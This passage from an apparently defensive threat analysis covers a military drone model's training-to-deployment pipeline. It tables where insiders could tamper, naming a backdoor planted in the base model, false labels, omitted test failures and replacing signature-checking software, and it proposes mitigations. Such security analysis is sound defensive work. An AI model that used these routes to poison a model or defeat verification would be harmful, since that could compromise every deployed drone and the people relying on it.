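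| The team upgrades an outside library | Yes | The library's maintainer can hide a fault in the new version |
| Crews film the footage and staff label it | Yes | A labeller can enter false labels before anyone signs |
| Two approvers sign the dataset | No | Any later change gives a different digest |
| The run loads the current model as its base | Not any more | Someone may have planted a backdoor before the records began |
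| The cluster trains the new model | No | The nodes check the manifest, and a second cluster repeats the run |
| Engineers compress the weights | No | Compression runs as a separate approved job |
| Testers evaluate the model | Yes | A tester can leave out a bad result |
| Three approvers release the weights | No | The gate counts their signatures |
| A courier carries the file to the classified network | No | The receiving side checks the digest, though the courier can delay delivery |
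| A technician enters the runtime settings | Yes | The signed release doesn't include them |
| A technician installs the model | Yes | With physical access, they may be able to replace the software that checks signatures |
| A crew flies the drone | Yes | An operator can change the map and other live inputs |

The testing step is easy to miss because it doesn't change the weights. The three release approvers rely on the test report, so a tester who leaves out the failures on snow can mislead all of them. The programme could run the tests as an approved job with a fixed set of images and have the testing service sign the complete results. Someone other than the developers should choose the images.

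For installation, each aircraft could display the digest of its loaded weights and settings at start-up, and a second technician could compare it with the signed release. This catches mistakes and simple swaps, but a technician could defeat it by replacing the software that computes the digest, unless a security chip on the aircraft checks that software first.

The programme should probably deal with the labellers and testers before the technicians. A dishonest technician can alter only the aircraft they work on, perhaps a few a week, whereas a false label or a missing test result can affect every drone in the fleet on the day of release.
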